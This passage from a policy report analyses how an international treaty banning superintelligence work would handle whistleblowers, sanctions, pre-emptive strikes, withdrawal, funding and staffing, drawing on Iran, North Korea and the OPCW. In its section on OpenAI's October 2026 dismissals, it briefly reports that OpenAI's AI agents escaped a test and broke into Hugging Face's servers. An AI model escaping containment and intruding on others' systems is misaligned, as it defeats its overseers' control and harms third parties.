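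The MIRI draft does not require rewards for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues mention them as a possible addition but worry that governments would see them as paying citizens to betray their own countries. Scher's later catalogue is more favourable and suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The SEC has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants who use a lawyer can stay anonymous and still collect a reward.

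The SEC pays whistleblowers out of fines, but a government caught with a hidden data centre might surrender chips rather than money. The reward could instead be a percentage of the chips' value. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, so a 10% reward would be about $3 million, roughly what one of the best-paid AI engineers earns in a year. For 100,000 chips, it would be over $300 million. Other member countries would probably have to pay the reward.

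A recent dispute shows why inspected governments dislike rewards. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), which describes a confidential IAEA report, Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the agency. Iran stressed that the IAEA must keep its work confidential and that nobody should misuse information about Iranian sites. Iran attributed its refusal to discuss new inspections to American threats of further attacks, so the reward seems to have been another grievance rather than the cause.

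Still, Iran's worry applies to any treaty with inspectors, because a host that knows its rival pays for secrets may suspect that inspectors will sell them. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by paying rewards from a common fund, instead of an American or Chinese one, and making its own staff ineligible for them.

### How likely is someone to talk?

Suppose *N* people know about a violation and each has the same small chance *p* of reporting it in any year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one of them reports it within *t* years is

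1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵗ.

With 300 insiders and a yearly chance of 0.1% each, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%.

The best-known estimate of *p* is far lower. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, published in PLOS ONE in 2016, the physicist David Robert Grimes asked whether huge supposed plots, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. He worked backwards from three exposed secrets: the surveillance Snowden revealed, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated. His lowest estimate was about 4 in a million per person per year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 300 insiders would report within five years is 0.6%.

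That figure is a poor guide to a secret AI project. Grimes chose the lowest of his three estimates to be generous to people who believe in conspiracies. His FBI case implies a rate about 60 times higher, which would raise the chance from 0.6% to 31%. The low estimate also assumes that all of the National Security Agency's roughly 30,000 employees knew the secret. If only 1,000 did, the rate per insider would be 30 times higher. On the other hand, Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which makes people look more talkative than they are. His formula also has a flaw that does not affect this example. If the number of plotters shrinks over time, the calculated chance that the secret has already come out can fall, which is impossible.

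Other cases vary just as widely. At least four people at Los Alamos, the American atomic bomb laboratory, passed secrets to the Soviet Union during the Second World War. The laboratory averaged perhaps 3,000 staff over about two years, which implies a rate near 0.07% a year. By contrast, the Soviet biological weapons programme employed some 60,000 people, and its first senior defector did not leave until 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

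| Case | People assumed to know | Years | Yearly chance per person | Chance that one of 300 reports within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 60,000 | 14 | about 1 in a million | 0.2% |
| NSA surveillance (Grimes) | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million | 0.6% |
| FBI forensics (Grimes) | 500 | 6 | 0.02% | 31% |
| Los Alamos spies | 3,000 | 2 | 0.07% | 63% |
| Illustrative assumption | 300 | – | 0.1% | 78% |

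The two lowest rates come from the two cases with the most people, probably because most of those people did not know the whole secret. The higher rates seem more plausible for a project where 300 people understood what they were doing. But these few famous cases cannot show whether the true rate is closer to 0.01% or 0.1%.

Scher and colleagues expect that some people inside a secret project would themselves fear superintelligence, and a safe channel would make reporting it less risky for them. Scher also suggests that world leaders publicly tell their officials to report forbidden work, even if a superior ordered it. As a precedent, Scher cites a 1973 order from the head of the CIA for all staff to report activities outside the agency's legal role.

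But a government would pick staff who did not share the fear, and could keep the group small. If only 30 people knew, the 78% would fall to 14%. Such small groups would be more practical if AI did most of the research. Insiders also influence one another, so the arrest of one might silence the rest.

Insiders have less time to report a quick violation. If each of 300 insiders has a 0.1% chance per year of reporting a project, the chance that at least one does so is 45% during two years of construction, but only about 2% during the 29 days in which 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A channel would therefore help most if builders, chip buyers and electricians knew about it, not just AI researchers. The secretariat would also have to believe the reports. If it acted on only half of the true ones, the chance of exposure over five years would drop from 78% to 53%.

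### Legal protection for AI workers today

The United States has no federal law designed to protect AI whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for one, explain that protections for private employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. A capability prohibition would partly close this gap by making large training runs crimes or regulatory offences. Workers would still need a legal right to report such runs to a foreign inspector.

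The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. According to congress.wiki's summary of the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025 and has not advanced since. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass and improve these protections.

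California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. It mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an electrician who came across a hidden cluster might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the law's coverage and weakened its safeguards. Most other states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York is an exception.

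The European Union has broader rules. Its AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive of 2019 to people who report breaches of the Act. Under the directive, an employer who punishes someone after they make a report must prove that the punishment had another cause. But the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, so it would offer little help to someone at a military data centre.

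### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

People can disagree about whether an employee has reported a danger or betrayed a confidence, even when no classified information is involved. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

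The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak was a contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable to humans, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary that sides with the researchers, Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because of a fault in OpenAI's systems, and reported it within minutes.

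On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of Congress asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared and with whom. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, writes that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and the setting doesn't show what the researchers wrote, though OpenAI may have seen it as an attempt to hide a leak. The members of Congress also said that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face incident, and that the executives replied that testing had to move quickly. If so, the employees had an internal channel, but using it did not lead to action.

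The public cannot tell which account of the firings is right because it has not seen the messages or the company's full evidence. The MIRI draft might not have protected the researchers. It protects reports to governments and the secretariat, which would not include reports to METR. It also covers reports of violations and extinction risks, while the researchers describe their contacts as normal work. Under the draft, a complaint about retaliation would go to the council, so American and Chinese diplomats would have to judge an employment dispute. A treaty could instead protect contact with approved outside evaluators and send disputes to an independent tribunal that could read the confidential material.

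Inspectorates have similar disputes with their own staff. In 2019 leaked documents showed that some OPCW inspectors disagreed with the organisation's report on a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Their supporters accused the OPCW of suppressing dissent. An OPCW inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality, and its head said they were not whistleblowers. The MIRI draft protects people who report treaty violations but doesn't clearly cover a secretariat employee who thinks the secretariat has made a mistake.

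### False and malicious reports

A channel that is easy to use will attract bad reports as well as good ones. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, and two people sent more than half of them. Suppose the AI secretariat received 1,000 reports a year, of which 10 were true. If its analysts accepted 90% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones, they would be left with 9 true reports and about 50 false ones. If they then checked these against electricity and chip records, and this second check was independent and equally accurate, about 8 true reports and 2 or 3 false ones would remain, few enough to inspect.

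A false report can do great harm if nobody checks it independently. An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used this claim to justify the 2003 invasion, although the CIA had been unable to question him directly. He admitted in 2011 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein. Asylum and rewards give people more reasons to invent or exaggerate, so the treaty body should pay only after inspectors have confirmed a report.

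Governments could also plant reports. The United States might invent a tip to get inspectors into a Chinese radar station, or China might invent one to use up some of the 20 challenge inspections that the draft allows in the United States each year. The American and Chinese vetoes would limit this abuse.

The MIRI draft has no penalties for people who lie, and its "good faith" test could deny protection to honest people. A government might argue that an engineer who wanted a reward or resented a manager had acted in bad faith, even if the engineer's report of hidden chips was true. The European directive avoids this by basing protection on whether people had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true, whatever their motives. It also requires penalties for knowingly false reports.

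## Responding to violations and withdrawal

Once inspectors or a whistleblower expose a violation, governments must decide how to respond. No arms control inspectorate can force a country to comply. The IAEA can cut off technical help and report a country to the UN Security Council. The OPCW can suspend a member's voting rights, as it did with Syria, and recommend sanctions. After that, the outcome depends on what powerful governments are willing to do.

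### From a complaint to an air strike

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a government accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is not good enough, the accuser can ask the council to collect documents, hold closed technical meetings or approve a challenge inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". The council has no deadline, and the United States or China could veto the finding.

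The protective actions in Article XII range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member could act without the council's permission, but would need "credible evidence" that someone was developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or was about to. Members could also take these actions against a country that had never joined.

The draft also requires any action to be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, a government should first try sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and the Security Council. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. In return, other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the attack afterwards.

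The threshold for action is low because breaking the training limits counts as trying to build superintelligence. A secret run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, smaller than DeepSeek-V3's, might meet it. Proportionality should rule out bombing a university over such a run, but the attacker would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

### Iran from 2002 to 2026

Scher and colleagues cite Iran as a clear modern precedent for protective actions. Governments have tried almost all the actions the draft lists against Iran, including sanctions, sabotage and bombing.

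In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors went there the following February and soon learned that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment during talks, but the talks failed, and in February 2006 the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council. The council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the group's disclosure.

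Sanctions seriously damaged Iran's economy, especially after the European Union stopped buying its oil in 2012, but Iran kept adding centrifuges and had about 19,000 by 2013. In July 2015 it agreed with six powers, including the United States, to remove about two thirds of them, give up most of its enriched uranium and accept unusually close inspections. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. The deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

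The deal also kept a Security Council veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and a veto of that vote would bring them back.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States reimposed sanctions, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. From 2021 it enriched uranium to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons, and restricted inspections. According to the Associated Press, its stockpile of 60% enriched uranium reached 440.9 kg. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten of the IAEA's "significant quantities".

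On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but could not, because Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the bombing nine days later. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, complaining that the agency had not condemned the attacks, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. In September, Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 mechanism to restore UN sanctions, over Russian and Chinese objections.

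The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and striking command posts, missile sites and nuclear facilities. In June, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, expected inspections to follow, but Iran said they would have to wait for a final deal.

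In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The immediate reason was Iran's failure to cooperate with a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Security Council met in October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto further sanctions.

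### What each side wants

By mid-November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. They had not verified the highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although the IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks. The agency did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

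The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they told the IAEA's board that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out and that it was up to Iran to let them in. Grossi also calls access Iran's legal obligation.

Iran says it will resume full cooperation when conditions allow, but not while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect. Some members of parliament want to go further, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes a debate about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

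The Western governments have the stronger legal case, because Iran's safeguards agreement has no exception for a country under attack. But Iran told the IAEA about a plant a day before the bombing began. The attack must have taken far longer than a day to plan, so neither the declaration nor the board's finding is likely to have caused it. Even so, Iran has reason to worry that any location it gives to inspectors will become a target.

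### Does force support inspection?

The June 2025 strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged its three known operating enrichment plants, and Iran is not known to have built a bomb since. But before the strikes, the IAEA knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had. The bombing probably made it harder for Iran to produce a large arsenal, but it also made it harder to detect a first bomb built from the uranium Iran already had.

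Earlier attacks had mixed results:

- Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Some historians think this pushed Saddam Hussein into the much larger secret programme that inspectors uncovered ten years later.
- The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998 because it was obstructing UN inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.
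- Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Syria is not known to have tried to build another.
- The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli project, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them fairly quickly but did not expel inspectors.

Scher and colleagues list the 1998 bombing as a precedent for protective actions, but it counts against using force to defend an inspection regime. Force works badly when the attacker also needs the target's government to keep admitting inspectors afterwards. It seems to work best against a single building that is expensive to replace.

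Like the Syrian reactor, a data centre is large and fragile, and a violator under a chip embargo would struggle to replace it. But bombing it would not destroy copies of a trained model that the operator had already moved elsewhere. The country might also respond by expelling inspectors from its declared sites. If a government had 500,000 registered H100-equivalents and another 20,000 at a secret site, an air strike could destroy the 20,000 but leave the rest of the world unable to monitor the 500,000.

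### North Korea's withdrawal

A government can also escape inspection by leaving the treaty. In 1993 North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites and gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA supervision, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

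North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993. Other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the council did little until October 2006, when it imposed broad sanctions. That was five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and 45 months after the withdrawal. North Korea has since tested five more bombs, and outside estimates put its arsenal at around 50 warheads. Scher and colleagues accept that the penalties were not enough to stop North Korea.

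Nobody used force either. The United States considered bombing the Yongbyon nuclear site in 1994, but a war could have killed a huge number of people in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. Once North Korea had nuclear weapons, an attack would have been even riskier. Other governments can compare this with Iran, which stayed in the treaty without a bomb and suffered two rounds of attacks. They might conclude that a country planning to break out should do it quickly.

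### Leaving an AI treaty

Article XV of the MIRI draft is meant to prevent a sudden exit like North Korea's. As in the nuclear and chemical treaties, a country may leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". But it must give much longer notice, and must use that time to get rid of its AI hardware.

| Agreement | Notice of withdrawal | What a leaving country must give up |
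|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | nothing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | nothing |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 6 months | nothing |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | nothing |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment |

The leaving country would have to destroy this hardware or send it somewhere the council had approved. After that it could not buy AI chips from members, and it would still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they found no real precedent for such terms.

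The terms would be hard to enforce against the governments that matter most. A government that wanted to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to spend its last year in the treaty giving up its chips, though its refusal would at least give the others an early and unmistakable warning. If a small country left, the others could respond with an embargo or harsher measures. If the United States or China left, the other would have to either confront a nuclear power or race it. The American exit from the Iran deal shows that the country that leaves may be the one everyone relied on for enforcement.

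Scher and colleagues mention three stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips. New chips could need a licence that several governments must keep renewing. Or countries could put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them after a withdrawal.

Licences would work like the snapback sanctions in the Iran deal, because the penalty would follow unless governments agreed to prevent it. The penalty could also take effect within hours. But a government that could switch off a rival's chips could use that power in a trade dispute, or shut down hospitals and banks by mistake. Hidden chips made before the treaty would have no such controls.

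### Could sanctions work in time?

Iran's year-long breakout time under the 2015 deal gave other governments time to notice a violation, argue about it and respond. For AI, breakout time depends on how many chips the violator has and on how much computation a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows. The table extends the estimates for missing chips to larger training runs and more chips, and assumes no failed attempts.

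| Training run | 100,000 H100-equivalents in a hidden site | 1 million H100-equivalents seized from declared sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 8 years | 10 months |

The first row is probably too pessimistic for 2025 methods, since xAI used five times as much computation for Grok 4 and did not get superintelligence. Better methods would make the short times more realistic. If a government expelled the inspectors and used a million chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would finish before the draft's five-day deadline for the government to explain itself.

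The Security Council can impose sanctions quickly when its permanent members agree. It embargoed Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. But Iraq was still in Kuwait when the war began five months later, and the first UN sanctions on Iran came more than eight years before the 2015 deal. Sanctions take time to cause hardship, and leaders often let their people endure it for years. Sanctions could work within an AI breakout time only in the slower cases in the table.

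Governments would have more time to respond if they caught the violator earlier. A large data centre might take two years to build, and refusing to sell chips, fast memory or spare parts during construction would interfere with the project directly, unlike an oil embargo. The threat of sanctions could also deter a government that had not yet decided to cheat. Once a large run had started, only remote shutdown, sabotage and military attack would be likely to work fast enough.

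Scher and colleagues considered lengthening the breakout time by destroying existing chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then take a decade or more to build what it needed, leaving plenty of time for diplomacy. They decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth losing today's AI services, because they expect inspectors to be able to monitor the chips. Keeping the chips and factories makes the draft more dependent on the threat of force.

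### An "IAEA for AI" would not be enough

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues from the Iranian crisis that good inspectors cannot prevent a conflict by themselves. He supports the idea of an international AI inspectorate and thinks chips would be easier to track than nuclear material. But he points out that Iran was bombed even though the IAEA had considerable access there and almost nobody doubted its expert staff's main findings.

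Brundage describes several limits of inspection. An inspectorate cannot say what to do about a government that refuses to follow the rules. Inspectors are also better at measuring equipment than intentions. They could establish how much uranium Iran had enriched, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to make a weapon. In AI, inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres and still not know that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. A dangerous change in AI might also take only hours or even seconds, though Brundage stresses that it might take months.

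The MIRI draft would partly avoid the problem of judging intentions by presuming them from the size of a training run, but it would not make governments agree on a response. Brundage thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had survived, which suggests that inspectors need the backing of a political agreement that both sides prefer to conflict.

### The argument over pre-emptive force

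Most arms control treaties do not mention using force against violators. Scher and colleagues make the threat explicit because they think deterrence is essential to the ban. A clear threat could stop any leaders who believe that superintelligence would make them powerful rather than kill them. Scher and colleagues also argue that governments will attack if they feel endangered enough, whatever a treaty says, so it is better to agree in advance on when an attack is acceptable and when it must stop. The attacks on Iran, which no treaty authorised, support this argument.

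Critics could reply that a licence to attack would make attacks more common. The attacker would decide whether its evidence was credible, and the council would judge only afterwards. The United States and China could each veto a finding against its own attack. In 2003 the American government said it had convincing evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and it was wrong. Under the draft, a member whose data centre was attacked on equally mistaken evidence would be obliged not to retaliate.

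The legal basis is also weak. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a country may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but far fewer would extend this to a computer program that might become dangerous. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Members of an AI treaty could change the rules among themselves, but they could not take away the rights of countries that did not join.

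It is also unclear whether the limits on protective actions would hold during a war. The draft forbids regime change, but the February 2026 attacks on Iran killed the country's head of state and hit many targets unrelated to enrichment. An attacker could argue that a government determined to build superintelligence would start again unless it was removed from power.

The worst case is an attack by one nuclear power on another. If American aircraft bombed a Chinese data centre, a promise in a treaty would probably not stop China from retaliating, and the fighting might escalate to nuclear war. Both governments would know this, so the threat of attack is most believable against countries without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally. Scher and colleagues might answer that a government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would accept even that risk. But if its rival did not share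 that belief, each side could easily misjudge how far the other would go.

Drafters could reduce these dangers without removing the threat of force. They could require a government to show its evidence to a panel of technical experts from other countries before attacking, unless a dangerous run was about to finish. They could also rule out attacks over small breaches by setting a separate, much higher limit for the use of force, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. A violator could then exceed the training limit a hundredfold before facing an air strike, but other governments would be less likely to start a war over a run that posed little danger.

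## Money, staff and survival over decades

A government can also weaken an inspectorate by paying its dues late. On 23 November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the new head of the OPCW, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget for the year. The main cause was unpaid American dues, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). Dallafior said operations would pause in December while the organisation took stock, and the destruction of the munitions found in Syria might have to stop.

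In October, Koblentz (2026) wrote in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Days earlier, Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, described limits on US funding for two agencies, although the State Department considered that both agencies directly advanced US national security. The United States had not left the Chemical Weapons Convention or announced any plan to.

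### How one late payer can stop the work

The OPCW, like most international bodies, gets its regular income from compulsory dues called assessed contributions. Members approve a budget, then divide it using a United Nations scale based mainly on national income. The United States pays the maximum share, 22%, and China pays about 20%. On a budget of €83 million, the American share is about €18 million, close to the amount missing in November.

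Losing a quarter of the budget can stop much more than a quarter of the work. If salaries and rent take up three quarters of an agency's spending and it loses the rest, it can still pay its inspectors but can't send them anywhere. Other members could cover the gap, but if the United States stopped paying a 22% share, everyone else's dues would have to rise by 28% (22 ÷ 78).

The penalties for paying late are weak. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member loses its vote only when it owes at least as much as its dues for the previous two years. A government that withholds its dues does not have to give notice or explain why, as it would if it left the convention, and it can keep its vote and go on receiving inspectors' reports for some time. The United States has paid many international bodies late since the 1980s, usually in the last months of the year, because its own financial year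 starts in October.

### Doing more with the same money

From the mid-1980s until 2003, the IAEA's members let its regular budget grow little faster than inflation, while the agency took on the investigations in Iraq and North Korea, new inspections in former Soviet republics and the first visits under the Additional Protocol. Members then approved an increase, mostly for safeguards. In 2008 a commission of senior political figures recommended roughly doubling the agency's budget by 2020, but members never came close to doing so.

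By the early 2020s the IAEA's regular budget included about €150 million a year for safeguards. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards had grown by roughly a quarter during the 2010s, much faster than the budget after inflation. The agency safeguards 200,000 "significant quantities", each roughly a bomb's worth of material, and spends about €750 a year on each. Cameras and remote sensors have made monitoring easier, and governments also make voluntary contributions, but they choose what those contributions pay for. Contributions covered much of the cost of monitoring the 2015 Iran deal, for instance, so that work depended on governments' continued interest.

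The most encouraging precedent is the organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Governments created it in 1996 to build a monitoring network while they waited for 44 named countries to ratify the treaty. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is therefore not in force, yet the organisation has lasted thirty years, and for most of that time the United States has paid over a fifth of its costs. It has a budget of around $130 million and more than 300 working stations and laboratories, and its network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

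The test-ban organisation has probably lasted because its stations send members useful earthquake and radiation data every day, which tsunami warning centres also use. Hosting a station also requires little of a country. The organisation has no right to send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect, so it has never had to confront a powerful member as an AI inspectorate might.

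### Keeping experts

The OPCW limits most of its professional staff to seven years. Members wanted to spread jobs among nationalities, bring in recent experience and avoid a permanent bureaucracy. If everyone served the full term and vacancies came up evenly, a seventh of the staff would leave each year, and the average employee would have been there for three and a half years.

The OPCW normally limits staff to seven years, which is short compared with its hardest cases. Syria made its first declaration in 2013, so everyone who examined it then would have left by 2020, while most of the questions about it were still open. Their successors would have the files but would not know which officials had hesitated over which answers. The OPCW can make exceptions, and the IAEA, which has a similar limit, gives some safeguards staff longer contracts.

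A seven-year limit on staff service might suit the first years of an AI ban, when methods would still be changing and recent industry experience would be valuable. Later, departing staff would be harder to replace. The OPCW can hire chemists from a large legal industry, but twenty years into an AI ban, nobody could have lawfully trained a leading model since it began. The secretariat would have to teach its own experts and keep them. American nuclear weapons laboratories have faced this problem since the last US test in 1992. They use simulations, old data and small experiments to train physicists who have never seen a test, at a cost of billions of dollars a year.

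### Competing with AI companies

Senior AI engineers can earn several times as much as an international inspector, and sometimes more than twenty times as much. Matching that pay for a hundred experts, at $1 million each, would cost an inspectorate $100 million, more than the OPCW's entire budget of $91 million.

Public institutions may not always need to match company pay to hire AI researchers. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute has advertised senior jobs at up to about £145,000 and still hired researchers from leading companies, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some people will evidently take a large pay cut for work they think is important, especially if they get unusual access to new models. It is less clear that they would take one to check serial numbers in a remote data centre, or that they would still want the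 job after ten years.

An AI secretariat could keep most of its staff on ordinary international pay and reserve a special scale for the few experts who reviewed training code. Under a ban, companies would still want people who could run existing models cheaply, and an inspector who hoped to join one of these companies might be reluctant to offend it. It would help to make inspectors wait before joining a company they had inspected, though the secretariat would have to pay them more to accept this restriction.

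Governments could also lend staff and keep paying them, as they do for some specialists at the IAEA. This would avoid the salary problem, but a government could recall its experts during a dispute. The MIRI draft already relies heavily on American and Chinese inspectors. If the United States and China also supplied most of the expertise, the secretariat would have little of its own.

### How long international organisations last

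International organisations close more often than many scholars had assumed. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 bodies created between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39%, had ended. Members had dissolved 58, replaced 61 with successors and merged 40 into other bodies. Another 48 had faded away, which the study defines as more than ten years without activity.

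The bodies that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and 22% did not survive their first decade. That average does not predict how long the surviving bodies will last, but the figures suggest that the early decades are the most dangerous. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that the risk levels off after about 50 years.

If an organisation has the same chance *q* of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − q)ⁿ. Over 50 years, that gives

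0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% if the yearly chance is 1%, and

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% if it is 2%.

Some of the historical rates are higher than these two figures and some are lower. For each of four decades, the table shows the yearly chance of an organisation ending, calculated from the share of existing organisations that ended in that decade, and what that chance implies over 50 years.

| Decade | Share that ended | Equivalent yearly chance | Chance of lasting 50 years at that rate |
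|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 29% | 3.4% | 18% |
| 1980s | 5% | 0.5% | 77% |
| 1990s | 18% | 1.9% | 38% |
| 2000s | 8% | 0.8% | 67% |

An organisation's risk of closure would vary over 50 years, because closures cluster around wars and other upheavals. *What Kills International Organizations?*, a later article based on a similar dataset, also finds that external shocks are a leading cause of closure. A ban lasting half a century would probably have to survive at least one such shock.

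Survival also varied by type of organisation. Of bodies with worldwide membership, 28% had ended, compared with 41% of regional ones. Excluding bodies that merged or had successors, security bodies were about 1.8 times as likely as economic bodies to end in a given year. Technical and scientific bodies survived best, perhaps because governments rarely fight over postal rates or units of measurement. An AI inspectorate would do technical work, but on a security issue.

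Size may matter more than any of this. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found that only 10% of major organisations had ended, compared with 33% of minor ones. They counted a body as major if it had many members, strong institutions or a large staff. The IAEA and the OPCW qualify, and an AI inspectorate with thousands of staff would too. A yearly risk of 2% may therefore be too pessimistic. But large organisations may last partly because governments only build them for problems they expect to persist. One of the 21 major bodies that ended, the International Refugee Organization, closed in 1952 after its members decided they no longer needed it.

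### Organisations that survive but do little

An organisation can keep its building and its annual meeting long after it has stopped doing its job. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and sorted them into three groups:

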